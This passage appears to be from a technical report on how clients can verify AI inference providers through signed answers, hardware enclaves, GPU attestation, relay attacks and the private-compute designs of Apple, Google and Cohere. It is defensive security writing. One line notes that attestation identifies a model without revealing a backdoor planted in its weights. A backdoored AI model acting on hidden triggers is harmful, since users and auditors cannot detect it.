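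Even a signed false claim may not last as evidence. A provider can announce that someone stole its key, which invalidates every signature made with it, and an outsider cannot tell whether the theft really happened.

Signatures also do nothing for secrets in the request, which need encryption such as sealing to stay hidden from the router.

### Who signs answers in late 2026

No major provider appears to have begun signing its tool calls by November 2026. Liu and colleagues knew of none that did in April. Anthropic wrote in a November post, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), that users still could not check whether a response came from the promised model or whether an attacker had tampered with it. The post introduced FlashProve, a research prototype for proving which model produced an answer. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which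 AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic had not announced plans to build it into its commercial services.

In *Feature request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked for signed answers that a third party could verify. Nobody who replied knew of an existing way to get them. One person objected that OpenAI would have to protect a signing key across thousands of servers, some of them run by other companies. The user suggested a separate signing service with tighter access, which would keep the key off those servers. The critic also doubted that OpenAI would make money from the feature. That may be the bigger obstacle, since signing takes little computation. A provider may also be reluctant to give customers lasting evidence of what it claimed to have run.

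Some smaller services do sign their responses. According to EigenLabs' *Verify Signature*, its EigenAI service signs a string that joins the network identifier, model name, prompt and output without separators. This looks like a weakness. A router could add a sentence to the end of the prompt, then put the same sentence at the start of the answer it returns. Using the original prompt, the client would rebuild exactly the string that EigenAI signed, and the check would pass unless EigenLabs prevents this in some other way. Hashing the prompt and the answer separately, as sign-c does, avoids the problem.

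*AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), another individual proposal to the IETF, describes signed tool calls that were already in production in June 2026. Phala runs a gateway that issues a signed receipt for each answer. Ordinary client software does not check these receipts, so a client has to fetch the receipt and verify its signature with a special program. Before sending any prompts, that program also checks evidence of what software the gateway is running.

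## How an enclave proves what it is running

Evidence about what software a machine is running helps a customer only if the machine's owner cannot fake it. A list supplied by the provider is no more credible than the provider's other promises. Trusted hardware instead signs the evidence with a key that the manufacturer builds into the chip and that the machine's owner cannot read.

Cloud servers usually run software in virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. A program called the hypervisor starts the virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. On ordinary hardware the hypervisor can read and change all of their memory.

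### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

A confidential virtual machine is an enclave that holds a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains AMD's design and notes that the others differ mostly in naming and in the details of the firmware, the low-level software that the manufacturer supplies for the chip.

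AMD's server chips contain a small, separate security processor with its own firmware, which the hypervisor cannot access. This processor picks a random key for each confidential virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, which encrypts the virtual machine's data on its way to memory and decrypts it on the way back. A hypervisor that reads the memory gets only encrypted data. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the chip also encrypts its registers, which hold the values the virtual machine was working on.

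Encryption alone would not prevent all tampering. Suppose someone removes a name from a virtual machine's list of permitted users. A malicious hypervisor that had kept the old encrypted copy of the list could put it back, and it would decrypt correctly. SEV-SNP prevents this with a table that records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and where the page belongs in that machine's memory. The chip checks the table on every relevant access and raises an error if the access doesn't match.

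The virtual machine still needs the hypervisor for network access and storage. That data passes through shared memory that the hypervisor can read, so the virtual machine has to encrypt it first, for example with TLS.

### Extending the protection to the GPU

Large models mostly run on GPUs, which need unencrypted data. The data travels from the main processor to the GPU over PCIe, a connection inside the server. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, point out that devices for recording PCIe traffic are common test equipment. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and kept it in the newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200. The mode works only when the GPU is attached to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD or Intel processor.

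NVIDIA has published few details of how the mode works. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of it from patents and from observations of NVIDIA's software communicating with an H100. At startup, the driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a shared secret without sending it across the PCIe connection. From this secret they derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic, 44 in all on an H100.

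The driver encrypts each piece of data and puts it in a shared page of memory called a bounce buffer. The GPU fetches it from there, checks that nobody has changed it, and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides also count the messages, so the check also fails if someone resends an old message.

A firewall in the GPU blocks the rest of the server from the protected region and from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu, Valdez and colleagues read every register address they could reach from the host, and 99.78% of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 locations still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not fully documented what they are for. They also found that the driver encrypted its commands to the GPU but left most of the accompanying bookkeeping data readable and open to change, which an attacker might use to repeat, reorder or drop commands.

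According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 GPU does not encrypt its memory, which sits in the same package as its processor, but Blackwell GPUs do encrypt theirs. Data in an H100's memory is therefore safe only as long as the firewall holds and nobody opens the package to probe it.

Models too large for one GPU also send data between GPUs over a connection called NVLink. On Hopper servers, NVIDIA offers a mode that assigns all eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single confidential virtual machine. Traffic between the GPUs is not encrypted in this mode, which makes it faster. Blackwell servers encrypt this traffic.

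### Measurement and the signed report

As a confidential virtual machine starts, the security processor computes a measurement, a hash of the software loaded into it. It does this page by page:

$$m_i = H(m_{i-1},\ H(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i)$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the contents of the *i*th page, and *a*ᵢ, *t*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ are its address, type and set of permissions. Changing one byte, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final value, as in the hash chain that AEX uses for streamed answers.

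The measurement typically covers the startup firmware, the core of the operating system, its initial files and its startup options. It does not cover anything the virtual machine loads later, such as a model's weights, unless the measured software checks those files.

Once the virtual machine is running, its software can request a report of about one kilobyte from the security processor. The report contains the measurement, the firmware versions, settings such as whether debugging is allowed, and 64 bytes of "report data" that the software can choose freely. The security processor signs the whole report.

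The signing key comes from the firmware versions and secrets that AMD fuses into each chip during manufacturing. Each chip therefore has a different key for each combination of versions, and someone who learns one key cannot calculate the others from it. AMD issues a certificate for each key, which an intermediate AMD key signs. AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. Anyone with a genuine copy of the root key can trace a report back to AMD through this chain. Intel's version of the report, called a quote, comes from a small enclave that exists only to sign such reports.

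### The GPU's own report

The main processor's report does not show whether the GPU is genuine or in confidential mode. NVIDIA's GPUs produce their own reports, using a secret fused into each chip. At startup, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a signing key, so altering the firmware would change the key.

A program in the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It asks NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked. Then it requests the report and compares its measurements of the GPU's firmware and configuration with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the GPU runs programs only after these checks succeed.

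The GPU's report does not identify the model or the program that runs it. The software in the virtual machine controls both, so *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for running confidential services on cloud servers, bases trust in the whole system on the main processor. The client also needs evidence that the processor's report and the GPU's report come from the same server. Otherwise a provider could show a genuine report from a confidential GPU in one server while running the model on an ordinary GPU in another.

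One solution is to put the GPU's report inside the processor's report. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) places the GPU's report and details of the machine in the part of the Intel quote that software can fill, so Intel's signature covers both.

The tools for checking GPU reports are incomplete. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system for running AI in processor and GPU enclaves, used a checking service that recognised only some of the measurements from an H200 GPU, so the tests verified only those.

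### Tying the report to the connection

A genuine report does not show that the client is connected to the machine that produced it. Suppose a dishonest provider runs the approved software in an enclave and puts an ordinary server in front of it. The client connects to the server and requests a report, which the server gets from the enclave and passes on. The report passes the client's checks, so the client sends its prompt. The server reads the prompt, then forwards it to the enclave so that the answer looks right.

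Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) call this an endpoint-substitution relay in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*. The service seems normal to the client because the genuine enclave answers. *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018) already discussed such attacks.

The usual defence uses the report data. The software in the enclave generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one inside. It hashes the public key together with the client's nonce and puts the result in the report:

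$$d = H(k_{pub},\ n)$$

The client computes the same hash from its nonce and the key its connection is using. The ordinary server has a different key, so the hashes don't match and the client stops before sending anything. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a common version called RA-TLS, in which the server's certificate carries the report. This lets the client check the report during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys.

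This works only if the TLS connection ends inside the enclave. If a router or content delivery network decrypts the traffic first, the client has to encrypt the prompt separately with a key held in the enclave and send the result inside the TLS connection. Gu, Chen and colleagues describe a confidential inference service from Alibaba that does this. It resembles the sealing in sign-c, except that the provider's own staff cannot access the key.

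A large provider will have many enclaves, any of which might handle the request. C8s lets the client encrypt the prompt once with a random key, then encrypt that key separately for each enclave, which adds about 64 bytes per enclave. An attested service inside the system checks every enclave's report and signs a list of the enclaves' keys, so the client doesn't need to check each report itself.

When the report is tied to a public key, anyone who obtains the matching private key can pose as the enclave and show a valid report. Some designs tie the report to the provider's ordinary certificate key, and Gu, Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker who steals that key can pass both the identity check and the attestation check.

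*Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports relay attacks on all seven of the methods it analyzed for attesting during the handshake, including the combination of a client nonce and a server public key described above. The analysis used ProVerif, a program that searches protocols for attacks, and assumed that the attacker may learn the enclave's private key. The finding led to a public vulnerability notice with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In September 2026, one affected company, Privasys, switched to checking attestation after the handshake, while Sardar and colleagues considered products from Edgeless Systems and Meta still vulnerable.

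How much this matters in practice depends on how a key could leak. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that a leak would take a physical attack on the machine. Sardar and colleagues reply, in effect, that a key can also be guessable from the start, and cite a flaw that made some AMD processors return poorly randomised numbers while reporting success. An outside attacker probably has little chance either way, but a provider can physically attack machines it owns.

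The remedy is to tie the report to the current connection as well, so that a stolen long-lived key is no longer enough to impersonate the enclave. In TLS, each side contributes a new random value to every connection. Gu, Chen and colleagues built TLSLatch, which attests that the server's value came from inside the enclave and holds back the client's data until the check succeeds. The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* working group is developing a standard in this area.

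### One verification, check by check

Suppose a hospital's software is about to send a patient's record to a provider whose enclave runs on an AMD processor with Blackwell GPUs. The software sends a new nonce and receives the processor's report and certificates. The checks below follow Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, though a client can do them in a different order.

1. The signature chain. The hospital's software checks that the chip's key signed the report and that the certificates lead back to AMD's root key. It uses its own stored copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could replace one downloaded on the spot. It also looks for the chip's certificate in AMD's list of revoked ones. If it skipped this check, the provider would need no special hardware at all. It could write a report with any contents and sign it with a key of its own.

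2. The firmware version. The software rejects reports from firmware older than a minimum it has set. Otherwise the provider could deliberately run an old version with a known security hole and use the hole to read the enclave's memory. The signature would still be valid, since the chip is genuine.

3. The debug flag. Developers can start a confidential virtual machine in a debugging mode that lets the host decrypt its memory. The flag is a separate field from the measurement, so a virtual machine that is open to inspection can have exactly the measurement the hospital expects. NVIDIA's GPUs have a milder developer mode, which keeps the encryption on but exposes performance counters that might reveal something about the work in progress.

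4. The measurement. The software compares the measurement with the one it expects. Without this check, the provider could run any program it liked in a genuine and fully updated enclave, including one that stores every prompt.

5. The nonce. The software checks that the report data was made with the nonce it just sent, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report. An old report is no use by itself if the hospital also checks the key. However, if someone once stole an enclave's private key through a hole that has since been fixed, the old report and the stolen key would work together indefinitely.

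6. The key. The software checks that the report data was also made with the key that protects its connection. If it left this out, the other five checks would all pass during a relay attack, since the report is genuine, and the provider's ordinary server would read the patient's record.

Either the hospital's software or the measured software in the enclave must check the GPU's report in the same way. NVIDIA also runs a service that checks the combined evidence from the processor and the GPU. If the hospital relies on someone else's check, it has to trust that party as well. A message on the provider's website saying that verification succeeded offers no protection, because the provider controls the website.

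### Before the prompt, or after the answer

The hospital made its checks before sending anything. This order is necessary for privacy because the hospital cannot take back a record that has reached the wrong machine. Model developers can protect their weights in the same way, by encrypting them and releasing the key only to a virtual machine that has passed verification.

A receipt arrives with the answer or after it. To produce it, the enclave generates a signing key, puts the key's hash in the report data and signs each answer. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026), a system that lets parties who distrust one another compute together, uses a similar key to sign the list of programs and data they agreed on.

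An attested key weakens Song's objection to signed receipts because the measured program signs the answer, and the provider can't make it sign a different one without breaking into the enclave or exploiting a bug in the program. A client can also show the receipt to someone else later, whereas a verified connection is evidence only for the client that made it.

If a receipt is invalid, the hospital learns only after sending its patient's record that the record may have leaked. It can still discard the answer, and a coding agent can still refuse to run the tool call. A careful client therefore checks the enclave before sending data and the receipt afterwards, as Phala's program does. TLSLatch also has a faster mode that confirms connections in batches after a delay, which presumably weakens the protection of checking first.

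Neither check detects a break-in while the program is running. The measurement describes the virtual machine at startup, so if an attacker later takes over the program through a bug, new reports will contain the same measurement. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats the attestation at intervals, which would reveal a GPU that had left confidential mode but not a hijacked program.

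### What the hardware guarantees

The whole arrangement rests on three properties.

Execution integrity means the answer is what the measured program computed from the prompt. The host can stop the program or refuse to start it, but it cannot change the program's instructions or data unnoticed.

Memory confidentiality prevents someone who controls everything outside the enclave from reading the prompt, the weights or the answer in memory. They may still be able to infer information from the timing and size of the activity, or from which parts of memory the program uses. AMD's design is not meant to prevent most attacks of this kind.

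Attestation is unforgeable if a report passes the checks only when a genuine chip signed it for a virtual machine with the measurement and report data it contains. If the report data includes a public key, the holder of the matching private key is the enclave, as long as the private key has not leaked.

All three depend on the chip makers keeping their root keys secret, on firmware without exploitable holes, and on nobody physically attacking the running machine. Asad, McClurg and Andrade acknowledge that their design distrusts a cloud company as the hypervisor's operator but trusts it not to tamper with the hardware. Song notes that this kind of attestation ties a service to particular GPUs and does not extend to Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium AI chips.

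### What it costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the performance overhead of confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells confidential computing, ran each model on the same machine once with the protection and once without it. The main tests used MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights.

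| Setting | Throughput lost |
|---|---|
| One GPU, corrected software | under 1% |
| Four GPUs, long answers | about 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | about 3% |
| Eight GPUs, answers of 256 tokens | 14.4% |
| One GPU, standard software | 34–39% |

The calculations on the GPU run at almost full speed. The losses come from moving things in and out of it.

Each time the main processor sends the GPU a piece of work, called a kernel submission, the command has to pass through the encrypted channel. Protection raised the time per submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. A language model makes many submissions for each token. In a test program that imitated this, one step of 181 submissions took 2.6 milliseconds without protection and 6.4 with it. Recording the whole step in advance and submitting it as a single unit reduced these times to 2.50 and 2.59 milliseconds.

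In confidential mode, standard software also loses time when it copies each new token back to the main processor, because the GPU has to wait and can't carry on with the next step as it normally would. In one test, the share of time the GPU spent working fell from 74% to 57%. Moving the copying to a separate thread removes nearly all of this loss, but the software providers commonly use did not yet do this by default.

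Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes some slowdown that software cannot remove. When several GPUs share a model, they exchange intermediate results at every layer, and encryption cut the speed of direct transfers between them by 11% to 18%. Asad and Grunseid put the loss for the group exchanges that models rely on at about 10%, although their figures for one common type, a drop from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, work out to 16%. Most of the slowdown occurs while the model reads the prompt, so the overall loss shrinks as answers get longer. Splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss and still gave 94% of the speed.

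NVIDIA published its own test on a server with the newer B300 GPUs, which ran a version of Qwen3.5 with 397 billion weights at seven levels of load. The protection reduced throughput by 1.0% to 3.6% with long prompts and by 2.0% to 7.5% with short ones. The upper end is well above the 3% that Asad and Grunseid give as their main figure for eight GPUs, but they also measured losses of about 5% under heavy load. A provider that has configured its software well seems likely to lose between 1% and 8% of throughput. Both sets of results come from companies with something to sell, though the two companies agree on the causes of the losses.

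Neither test includes the time verification takes. NVIDIA says attestation normally happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to individual requests. A client that requests a fresh report for every new connection will wait a little longer each time.

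## From a measured program to a provider's promises

The hospital's software accepts an enclave when its measurement matches an expected value. If the provider supplies that value and nobody else has examined the program, a match shows only that the provider is running the program it chose, which could still copy every patient's record to a disk.

A measurement is a hash, and nobody can tell from a hash what a program does. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* likewise says that the hash means something to a customer only once it is tied to something real, such as an audit.

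Three companies have had to deal with this in services now in use. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design of a service for requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac to handle itself. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a similar service that Pixel phones use. The Canadian AI company Cohere sells businesses an encrypted version of its Model Vault, which runs each customer's model on dedicated servers, and Cohere's *Remote Attestation* explains how customers can check it.

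### What has to stand behind the hash

Even if a researcher finds nothing in a provider's published source code that stores prompts, the enclave runs a compiled binary, and the provider could have compiled it from a version with one extra line. The researcher can try to rule this out by compiling the published source and comparing the hash of the result with the hash of the enclave's binary. The hashes usually differ even if the provider is honest, because ordinary build tools insert the current time, folder names and whichever library versions they downloaded.

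A reproducible build removes these differences. The developers fix the compiler and every library to exact versions and set the timestamps to a constant, so the same source produces the same bytes on any machine. Anyone can then confirm that a measurement matches the code they have read. Cohere says that its server image, container policy (the rules on which programs may run) and inference software are open source and build reproducibly. Cohere's *Security Model* adds that some of the chip maker's and cloud company's underlying firmware is closed. Attestation identifies the version of that firmware, but customers can't read its code.

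Apple publishes the binaries of every production build, but source code for only some security-critical parts. Researchers can reverse-engineer a binary, though this is slower than reading source code and makes a well-hidden function easier to miss.

Someone also has to read the code. In 2025, ten consultants from NCC Group, a security firm hired by Google, spent 100 person-days reviewing Private AI Compute. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, report that the attestation and encryption code they reviewed was complex, written in several languages and hard to navigate. The AMD-based platform underneath was outside the scope of their review. An audit also applies only to the versions the auditors saw, so if the provider updates its software a week later, it is running code that no outsider has reviewed.

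Updates cause a more general problem, because every change to the software produces a new measurement. A client with a fixed list of approved measurements would stop working at each update until someone extended the list. Cohere's client, a proxy that customers run on their own machines, deals with this on AMD servers by downloading new lists automatically. It installs a list only if a valid signature ties it to Cohere's release process and to a public transparency log. This check stops an outsider from substituting a false list, but it doesn't show that anyone outside Cohere has read the new code.

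A transparency log makes a bad update hard to hide. The log hashes each entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes those, and repeats until one value, the root, is left. Changing or deleting an old entry changes the root. To show a client that a measurement is in the log, the operator sends the few hashes the client needs to recompute the root, about 20 for a log with a million entries. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries. The operator could still keep two logs and show one of them only to a victim, so clients or independent monitors need to compare the roots they receive.

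Without a log, a provider could build a version that stores prompts, sign it, and serve it to a single journalist. The journalist's client would receive a valid signature, and nobody else would see the program. If the client requires a log entry, the provider has to list that version where anyone can find it. The Trusted Computing Group cautions that a log doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it.

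Outsiders may also have to wait to inspect a build. Apple promises to publish each one within 90 days of listing it or when the relevant software updates are available, whichever is sooner. An iPhone could therefore send data to a build that outsiders know only as a hash. If the build turned out to be harmful, the log would preserve the evidence, but the build would already have received the data.

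Apple and Google also make it harder to single out one person. Both send requests through other companies' relays, which hide the user's internet address, and use credentials that don't identify the user. An Apple device encrypts each request for only a few machines, and the load balancer that picks them doesn't know who is asking. A harmful build would then reach random users instead of the journalist. Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of traffic through Google's relay might identify users under certain conditions. Google considers this risk theoretical because the traffic of many users obscures the pattern.

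All of this depends on the client refusing to connect when a check fails. Apple's devices and Cohere's proxy do this automatically. Cohere's web app shows a green shield next to each encrypted model, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns customers not to rely on the shield, because nothing ties it to their connection.

### How attestation can name a model

The startup measurement doesn't cover weights that load later, so the simplest solution is for the measured program to check them. The developers put the expected hash of the weights in the program, which hashes the weights as it loads them and stops if the hashes differ.

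Cohere's servers do something similar for their system disk. The startup settings contain a hash of the whole disk, and the operating system checks each part of the disk against it. Since the measurement covers the startup settings, it also fixes the disk's contents. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* says that changing the model changes the measurements. However, Cohere lists the firmware, kernel, inference workload and container policy as measured, but not the weights. A customer worried about model substitution would need to ask which value covers them.

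Another method is to encrypt the weights and release the key only to an attested machine. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how C8s does this:

1. The model developer encrypts the weights, which can then sit on anyone's storage.
2. The developer gives the key to a key broker, a service that runs in its own enclave, along with a policy saying which software may have it.
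3. The inference program starts in an enclave and sends the broker evidence of what it is.
4. The broker checks the evidence against the policy and sends the key only if both the program and its startup options match.
5. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory.

C8s attests a whole server, and the programs on it start only after the measurement, so two different programs on the same server have the same measurement. A broker that relied on that measurement alone would give either program the other's keys. Confidential AI had to give each program its own identity.

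In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for this kind of key release that also lets the developer withdraw access later. OPAQUE says it ran the exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the public demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary program with made-up evidence, so passing its 91 tests shows that the logic works but does not test the hardware.

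Key release mainly protects the developer by ensuring that only approved software can decrypt the weights. That software might also be able to load a cheaper, unencrypted model, so the client can tell which model answered only if the measured program cannot load any other weights.

### Property attestation

Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, put the model's hash into the evidence for an answer. This is a form of property attestation, which supports a claim about what a program did, such as "this answer came from this model". PAL\*M runs in an Intel confidential virtual machine with an H100 GPU. For a single answer, the measured program produces:

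$$E = \big(op,\ n,\ H(q),\ H(M),\ H(T),\ H(r),\ g\big)$$

Here *op* is the type of operation, *n* is a challenge from the requester, *q* is the question, *M* the weights, *T* the tokenizer (which converts text to tokens), *r* the answer and *g* the GPU's own evidence. The program puts these values in the report data. For a conversation, it adds a hash of everything said so far. A client can recompute the hashes of its own question and answer, but it must get the expected hash of the weights from someone it trusts.

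The same method works for training, fine-tuning, quantization and testing. This helps with quantized models, whose files don't match the hash the developer published. A provider can show that it made its 4-bit version from the published weights, and then that this version produced the answer.

Training data was harder to handle. A large dataset doesn't fit in protected memory, so the program reads records from an ordinary disk, usually in random order. The machine's operator could change a record after the program had hashed the dataset but before it used the record. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record as the program reads it and multiplies the results:

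$$D = \prod_i h(d_i \,\|\, i) \bmod p$$

Here *d*ᵢ is the *i*th record, *h* turns the record and its position into a large number, and *p* is a 2,048-bit prime. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so the records can be read in random order. Including the position exposes an operator who swaps two records.

The extra time PAL\*M takes depends on how much other work the machine is doing. These are the average times for some of the tests, with the extra time calculated as a share of the time without PAL\*M. In the tests marked "from disk", the program read its data from an ordinary disk.

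| Operation | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a single prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 198% |
| Session of 50 prompts, Llama-3.1-8B | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 13% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, from disk | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
| Training GPT-2, from disk | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Preparing a dataset, from disk | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 60% |

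Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead below 11% for common operations. They divide the extra time by the total time including the overhead, which makes the percentages smaller, and even by this measure the overhead for the 50-prompt session was 11.4%. Nearly all of the extra time for inference went into hashing the 15 GB of weights, which took 27 or 28 seconds whether the model answered one prompt or fifty. The overhead would probably be negligible for a service that hashed the weights once and kept them in protected memory.

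They also verified the protocol's intended security properties with Tamarin, a tool similar to ProVerif. This verification assumes that the hardware works as specified, and the design doesn't defend against physical attacks.

### When the weights are secret

A client can compare the hash in the evidence with the hash of its own copy of a public model, but with a closed model it has nothing to compare it with. It can still check that the hash is the same as yesterday's, which would reveal a silent swap. If the provider publishes the hash in a log, the client can also check that it is getting the same model as everyone else. But it can't check that the hash belongs to the model it was sold. A provider could have sold a small model under the name of a more expensive one from the first day, and the hash would never change.

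Attested testing can narrow this gap. PAL\*M can show that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a certain test. If the same hash appears in the evidence for an answer, the client knows that the model with that score wrote it, without seeing the weights. The provider could still train a small model on the test questions, so a score on a test the provider hasn't seen would be stronger evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes earlier research in which auditors run safety tests inside an enclave, so that outsiders can confirm which model they tested.

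The measured program could also report how many weights it loaded, which would expose the crudest substitutions. Developers of closed models often keep this number secret, so they may not agree to disclose it.

### Four promises, and the code each one needs

Providers promise, for example, not to store prompts. Attestation can guarantee such a promise only if the measured code leaves no way to break it.

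**No logging.** Private text can leave an enclave through log files, error messages, usage statistics, crash dumps (copies of a program's memory saved when it fails) and calls to outside services such as web search. The measured code has to block each of these routes or strictly limit what can pass through. Apple's servers have no general-purpose logging, and only predefined records that Apple has reviewed can leave. They also encrypt their data disks with a new random key at each restart, which makes any data from before the restart unreadable.

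Google disabled crash dumps and showed Anderson and colleagues, over a shared screen, that deliberately crashing the programs produced none. But Google's crash tool still displayed the programs' error output, including any private text a program wrote there. Google says it removes everything but fixed text from log messages wherever it handles user data. It admits it can't rule out bugs in this step, and the auditors had to take its word that no private data reaches the error output.

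Cohere has a separate setting for not keeping prompts. Its *Encryption & Key Management* says that Cohere retains nothing "when Zero Data Retention (ZDR) is enabled", so customers should check that this setting is on.

Some information still leaks. Cohere acknowledges that the name of the model, the timing of requests and the amount of data remain visible outside the enclave. Google's service doesn't pad messages to a standard length, so an observer can tell how long a prompt and its answer are.

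**No operator access.** The measured software must not include a remote shell, a debugger or any way to load new code while it is running. Apple left all of these out, and its servers run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine. Google says nobody can open a shell on the machines that run its models. Anderson and colleagues found Google's access rules reasonable but did not examine how Google enforces them. On Cohere's servers, the container policy allows only approved programs to start. The measurement must cover settings as well as code, because an option such as "write detailed logs" can break a promise without changing the program.

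**No hidden prompt.** The measured code must assemble the full text the model reads, and the provider's system prompt must be part of the measurement or appear in the evidence. If the program accepts a system prompt from outside, the measurement stays the same whatever the provider adds. PAL\*M's hash of the question would help only if it covered exactly what the model read. In Bicakci's design for scoring grant applications, the evidence covers the prompt template, the scoring rules and the applicant's text. An outside auditor can then confirm that the agency used the template it declared, without the applicants seeing the template.

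**No model substitution.** The measured code has to check the weights against the promised hash, refuse any that don't match, and never forward a request to a server outside the attested group, even when it is overloaded. It also has to lock the settings that can make the right model perform worse, such as the reasoning limit, the rules for cutting long conversations, and adapters (small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour). Otherwise a provider could serve the promised weights but halve the reasoning limit.

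Attestation identifies the program and possibly the model, but people still have to judge whether they behave well. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* notes that running verified software in an enclave doesn't remove the software's vulnerabilities. Bicakci says attestation can show that the right model processed an unaltered application under the right rules, but not that it made a good decision. If someone has planted a backdoor in the weights, attestation will correctly identify the model without revealing the backdoor.

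### Who can verify what in three services

Apple gives outside researchers the most to work with. A user's device sends data only to machines whose attested software appears in the public log. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for checking the log, downloading the binaries and running a release on a Mac. These tools use demonstration models, so researchers can study how the software handles data but not how the production models behave. Apple has also commissioned independent audits of its controls over the system that sets up the servers. Ordinary users rely on their devices to make the checks, and Apple also writes the devices' software.

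In June 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, using Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that Apple keeps an append-only, public-style ledger of the hardware. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, the evidence has to come from at least two independent vendors, so breaking one company's chip shouldn't be enough to expose user data. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

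Google's service checks its own attestation. The user's phone has a built-in public key, and a Google system called Keystore holds the matching private key. Keystore decrypts the user's data only for a server with a token from another Google system, Borg Prime, which issues the token after checking the server's attestation. The user therefore relies on Google to make the check. Google says that only the user can access the data, and that Google itself cannot. But Anderson and colleagues conclude that, while the design protects users well against rogue employees, Google could expose the data if it decided to do so "as a whole organization", for example by issuing false tokens.

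Google publishes the hashes of its server programs before they handle any traffic. In November 2025, it was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

Cohere's customers can check the most for themselves. On AMD servers, the customer's proxy sends a new nonce, checks the processor's evidence directly and asks NVIDIA's service to check the GPU's evidence. On Intel servers, Intel checks the evidence and issues a token that is valid for a few minutes, and the proxy checks the token. Cohere is more lenient about old firmware on Intel servers, where it causes a warning instead of a failure. Each answer comes with an attestation certificate that the customer can keep.

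It is less clear how much of the code customers can read. When the service launched in September 2026, Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that Cohere planned to make the full serving software open source, but Cohere's documentation describes the code as already open. A customer can settle the question by building the software and comparing the measurements.

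| Service | Who checks the evidence | What outsiders can inspect | Whom the user still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | The user's device | Production binaries, the log and some source code | Apple's device software and the chip makers |
| Google | Google's internal systems | Hashes of the programs and a summary of the audit | Google as a whole |
| Cohere on AMD | The customer's proxy, with NVIDIA for the GPU | Signed lists of measurements, and code that Cohere describes as open | The chip makers and the suppliers of closed firmware |
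| Cohere on Intel | Intel, then the customer's proxy | The same | The same, with Intel also as the checker |

### Attested access to the leading closed models

Google uses Private AI Compute to run its Gemini models, and Apple built its newest models with the technology behind Gemini. Both companies' private computing services support their own features on phones and computers. They don't cover a programmer whose coding agent uses a leading closed model through an API.

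OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to offer attested inference to ordinary API customers, although Anthropic has published research on it. Bicakci describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in an Intel enclave, with a public policy naming the approved model, software and system prompt. Cohere is the clearest example of a developer selling attested access to its own models, though its models are not among the most capable.

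Developers may instead send closed models to customers in encrypted form. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which the developer sends encrypted weights to a customer's own data centre, and the key arrives only after the machines pass attestation. Both sides can check what is running, and the customer controls which data goes in and what the system may log. Because the customer owns the hardware, the developer has to worry about a physical attack on the machine.

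## How trusted hardware fails when the provider owns the machine

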